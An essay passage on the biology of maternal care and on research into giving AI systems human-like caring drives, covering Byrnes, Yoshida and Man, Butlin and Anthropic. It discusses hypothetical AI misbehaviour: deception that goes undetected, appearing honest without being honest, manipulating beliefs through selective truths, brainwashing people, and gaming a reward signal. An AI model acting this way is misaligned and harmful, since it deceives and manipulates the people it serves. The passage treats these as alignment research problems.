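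Most evidence about the mechanisms of maternal care comes from rodents. A female rat that has never had young usually avoids pups at first. Late in pregnancy, a rat's progesterone falls while estrogen and prolactin act on the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, and she responds to her pups almost as soon as they are born. Oxytocin also helps, partly by making the hearing areas of the brain respond more strongly to pups' calls. Virgin rats often begin to care for pups after about a week with them, so the hormones speed up a change that can happen without pregnancy.

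In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in the medial preoptic area of mice that are important for parenting in both sexes. Destroying them impaired parental care. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but when the researchers switched these neurons on with light, the males groomed the pups instead. Later work found that some of the neurons promote grooming, while others, which connect to the dopamine system, make an animal work harder to reach the pups.

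Thagard is right that care in mammals has a specific biological basis. But the experiments suggest that hormones work by changing how strongly an animal responds to pups and how rewarding it finds them, and a program can change the weight it gives something without hormones. Thagard may still be right that a computer would feel nothing. For safety, though, what a system pursues matters more than whether it feels, and an agent without feelings could in principle pursue people's welfare reliably. The more practical difficulty is that engineers have no detector for human welfare comparable to the rodent's inherited ability to recognize pups by smell and calls.

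### Sharing another agent's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested what makes one artificial agent help another. They based the simplest version on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, had food and chose at every step whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the partner, which could not act. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10 percent chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent ate, and the trial ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

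The possessor's reward was the fall in its drive, as in other homeostatic agents. In some conditions, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

Each agent's drive was 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when its energy was low. The table gives the possessor's average reward for the next step, calculated here from these settings, when the possessor is full and its partner is hungry.

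| Reward depends on | Eat | Pass the food |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor's drive only | 0 | −0.29 |
| Both drives | 0 | 1.18 |

A possessor that passes the food might get hungry in the meantime, but with coupling, the relief of its partner's hunger more than makes up for this risk. If only the next step counted, a weight just above 0.1 would have been enough to favor passing, because the possessor's risk of going hungry when it doesn't eat is 0.1. If both agents are hungry, a possessor with a weight of 0.5 gets more reward by feeding itself first.

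Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each of four conditions. Agents without coupling rarely passed food, and their trials stayed short. Letting the agent with the food observe its partner's energy made almost no difference. Agents with coupling learned to share, and their trials became much longer. Coupled agents that couldn't observe their partner's energy passed food often, as a precaution, while those that could observe it passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

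A harder version replaced the direct readout with something like a facial expression, made of five visible numbers that a fixed network computed from each agent's energy. The possessor had access to its own energy level, so it could learn to decode its own expression and then apply the decoder to its partner's. It also had to carry food along a row of five squares. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived after training.

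| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats lasts about 333 steps in this world, so the agents in the first row hardly fed their partners. The coupled results had margins of error from about 500 to 800 steps, so the difference between 2,147 and 2,625 could be due to chance. Yoshida and Man can't yet explain why coupling helped even when the decoder was random.

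In a third environment, both agents could move, but one that ran too low on energy or had an accident couldn't move again until the other fed it. Only coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobile partner.

As expected, agents helped when helping was part of their reward. The more useful result is that knowing about another's need was not enough to make them help. Likewise, an AI system may understand human suffering perfectly and still have no reason to relieve it.

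The method would be harder to use with people. The decoder worked because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way, but a machine's internal states don't correspond to human facial expressions like that. The partner also had only one need and could not refuse food or object to how it was treated. And when the reward depends on a decoded expression, an agent could get the same reward by changing the expression without relieving the hunger.

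### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has worked out in more detail what a drive to care about people might consist of. In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces several social rewards. A simplified version of his account is

r = f × a × e

where e is how good or bad another person seems to feel, a is how important she seems, and f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If a friend's pain has an e of −5 and her importance is 1, the reward is −5. If a stranger in the same pain has an importance of 0.1, it is −0.5. If she is an enemy, the signs flip and her pain is pleasant. Byrnes thinks the circuit responds to beliefs about other people's feelings as well as to their faces and voices, because thought assessors supply part of its input. A friend's suffering can therefore hurt even when she is far away.

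He calls the reward a person gets from a friend's happiness "sympathy reward". When the friend is thinking about that person, the same circuit produces what he calls "approval reward", which makes it pleasant to be liked or admired and painful to be blamed.

Sympathy reward would lead an AI to want people to feel pleasure and avoid suffering. A powerful AI with only this reward might restrain everyone and give them heroin, or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure per unit of matter. Approval reward works against this. In people, it leads to pride, respect for others' wishes and a habit of following social norms, and most people wouldn't force a friend into a life of artificial pleasure. But it can also lead to a craving for status. An AI that simply wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

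Sympathy doesn't always lead people to help. If a friend's pain gives someone a reward of −5, looking away removes the penalty just as helping does, usually with less effort. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they avoid it. He explains this attention partly through approval reward, since it feels good to see oneself as compassionate. He also uses approval reward to explain why people feel better than usual after helping, whereas sympathy alone would only return them to normal.

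These proposals are about the brain, and the evidence for them is mostly everyday experience. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers how to build something like them into a future AI that learns as the brain does. The AI would need concepts of human emotions that the reward function could locate. One way is to give it emotions of its own and let it learn from them, as Yoshida and Man's decoder does with hunger. Byrnes leans toward having the AI watch a lot of video of people, after which programmers would find and label the concepts it had formed. The AI would also need a reason to pay attention to people, and it would have conversations in which they praised or criticized its work. Programmers could choose whose approval it cared about.

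### What to leave out

Byrnes warns against copying all human instincts into an AI. They developed in a human body and culture, at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behavior in a machine. Some, such as bloodlust, teenage angst and the desire for status, are also undesirable in an AI.

Spite seems easy to remove, since a programmer could fix f at 1 so that nobody counted as an enemy. Byrnes thinks the AI would still have reason enough to stop bullies, because it would sympathize with their victims. He is less sure that the rest of the design would still work. In his theory, people recognize another person's feelings partly by briefly feeling them too, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread people who did. It might need a little spite during training, or a different way to recognize it.

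He sees no need for a separate instinct of love because he thinks love works on much the same principles as sympathy and approval. On this view, a maternal instinct would have the same problems he expects with those two rewards.

### Caring about the wrong things

An AI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks humans start with inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and that experience and culture settle the harder cases. People differ in whether they care about flies, for example, and someone who has never thought about bees may start to care about them because her friends do.

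Parental care goes wrong in the same way. Reed warblers will feed a young cuckoo that has already pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because an open beak and loud begging are enough to trigger feeding. A machine with detectors for faces and voices could likewise direct its care at animated characters.

For an AI, Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and leave out other animals, expecting people to ask for animals to be treated well when they lose nothing by it. This would protect animals poorly, since much of what people do to them saves money. Tuning the detectors to people also leaves open whether the AI should care about other AI systems, which may speak and display faces but whose capacity for suffering is unknown.

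### Honesty when nobody could find out

Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If this is why people are honest, a drive for approval may fail in a superintelligence, which could think of lies that nobody would detect. The drive would then keep order only among beings of roughly equal power. Byrnes presents both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

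The optimist points out that Byrnes dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right. Fear of disapproval would predict the opposite. Pride in being honest explains this better. People can even want to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, who can't catch them and whom they have no reason to brainwash. The pessimist replies that pride may need regular contact with people who could object, since some people start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist counters that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years.

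Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. The evidence is thin, because nobody has had as much power over others as a superintelligence might, and Lee still had to deal with voters, colleagues and other countries.

How the agent comes to be proud of honesty therefore matters. Byrnes illustrates two routes with the example of a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. The man may take up wine because people he admires are impressed by it, or because he loves the taste and comes to admire others who share his interest. An AI that learns honesty by the first route will probably learn to seem honest, because people react to how honest it seems. Byrnes prefers the second route. He would make the AI dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things, hoping it would come to take pride in clear and truthful explanations.

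He admits that this describes his own temperament, and he can't yet explain in detail how a love of understanding leads to honesty toward others. Many people who love solving puzzles are not especially truthful. He calls the "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" his favorite plan, but says he also hates it and expects it to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### When good outcomes crowd out honesty

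An AI with both rewards would want certain outcomes, such as happy people, and would also want to be honest and respect social norms. Its desire for the outcomes might gradually prevail. Suppose the AI wants everyone to accept a life of artificial pleasure, which 5 percent of people now find attractive. It never lies or forces anyone, but it chooses which true things to mention, and support rises by one percentage point a year. After 46 years a majority is in favor, and the AI has never violated the norms of the time.

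Byrnes's optimist replies that an AI with real concern for honesty would notice what it was doing and object. The optimist argues that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. The pessimist doubts that concern for norms would be strong enough when a desirable outcome was at stake.

The optimist and the pessimist partly agree about the strength of sympathy. If it is overwhelming, the AI will pursue pleasure whatever the consequences, and if it is close to zero, it will have no effect. The optimist infers that some range in between must be safe. As the pessimist says, this doesn't necessarily follow. Sympathy strong enough to matter may also be strong enough to dominate the AI's behavior over many years, and nobody knows how to find the right strength. Byrnes considers the problem a real risk but no longer thinks it is unsolvable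 in principle.

### Serving what people find rewarding

A designer could also leave out human-like drives and have the AI serve ours. An AI with a hunger drive would look for its own energy, while one designed to satisfy people's hunger would cook them meals.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin asked whether an AI should promote what people value according to their brains' reward functions. People have these functions, in addition to desires and preferences, if their brains learn by reinforcement. Butlin found some reason to believe that powerful AI systems with this aim would help people live good lives, but unresolved questions about human psychology make this considerably uncertain.

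If rewards shape most of what people come to want, they may be a better guide to a satisfying life than a passing wish, and they come from company and play as well as food. But an inherited reward function also favors refined sugar and addictive drugs. The rats that starved while stimulating their own brains were receiving a great deal of reward.

Kaj Sotala had already suggested another target in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). He argued that preferences, in the usual sense of a ranking of options, do not adequately define human values. He proposed defining values as mental representations with attached feelings that vary with context and encode the brain's value function. An AI would then serve what a person has learned to care about.

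| Situation | Serving the reward function | Serving the value function |
|---|---|---|
| A woman refuses an addictive drug | Give her the drug | Keep it away from her |
| A boy refuses a vegetable he would enjoy | Get him to taste it | Leave it off his plate |
| A man wants a promotion he would hate | Steer him away from it | Help him get it |

The value function gives the better answer about the drug, but in the other two cases it reproduces the person's mistake. Neither target seems good enough by itself.

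Both also leave the AI free to change the person. It could raise her reward by stimulating her brain, or persuade her to value things that are easy to supply. A designer could require it to serve the values she has now, but this raises what Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma. If values can change freely, nobody can predict how they will change under a powerful AI's influence. Fixing them stops moral progress, and the fixed values may fit badly once technology has changed the world.

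### Considerate conduct learned from text

Language models learn what considerate behavior looks like from human text, and developers then reinforce it with examples and written principles rather than building in a drive like Byrnes's. Because the models can already distinguish a person from a teddy bear, developers can name the beings that deserve care instead of building a detector for them. But a model that can recognize considerate behavior won't necessarily behave that way, as with the agents that only observed a hungry partner.

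In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used older versions of the company's Claude models to study which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior almost to zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas of its own, although advising someone is quite different from being tempted oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

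The contrast suggests that a model learns more about good conduct from reasons and varied examples than from being drilled on the right answers. It also shows that a good test score can be misleading, although even the audits measured only behavior.

This kind of success is not typical. In an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Inherited drives may have an advantage here, because an animal has the same reward function in every situation. But consistent rewards don't ensure consistent values, since some people are kind at home and cruel to strangers.

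The case for a built-in drive is strongest for agents that keep learning after release. Byrnes holds that a desire lasts in such an agent only if rewards continue to support it. If its new work never rewarded helping people, the concern for them it had learned from text would fade, much as an inborn fear of spiders would fade in a child who met only harmless ones. A language model whose connections stay fixed doesn't lose its considerate habits this way, but an agent that learned for years from profits or exam results might lose them unless its reward function also gave it a continuing reason to care about the people it worked for.
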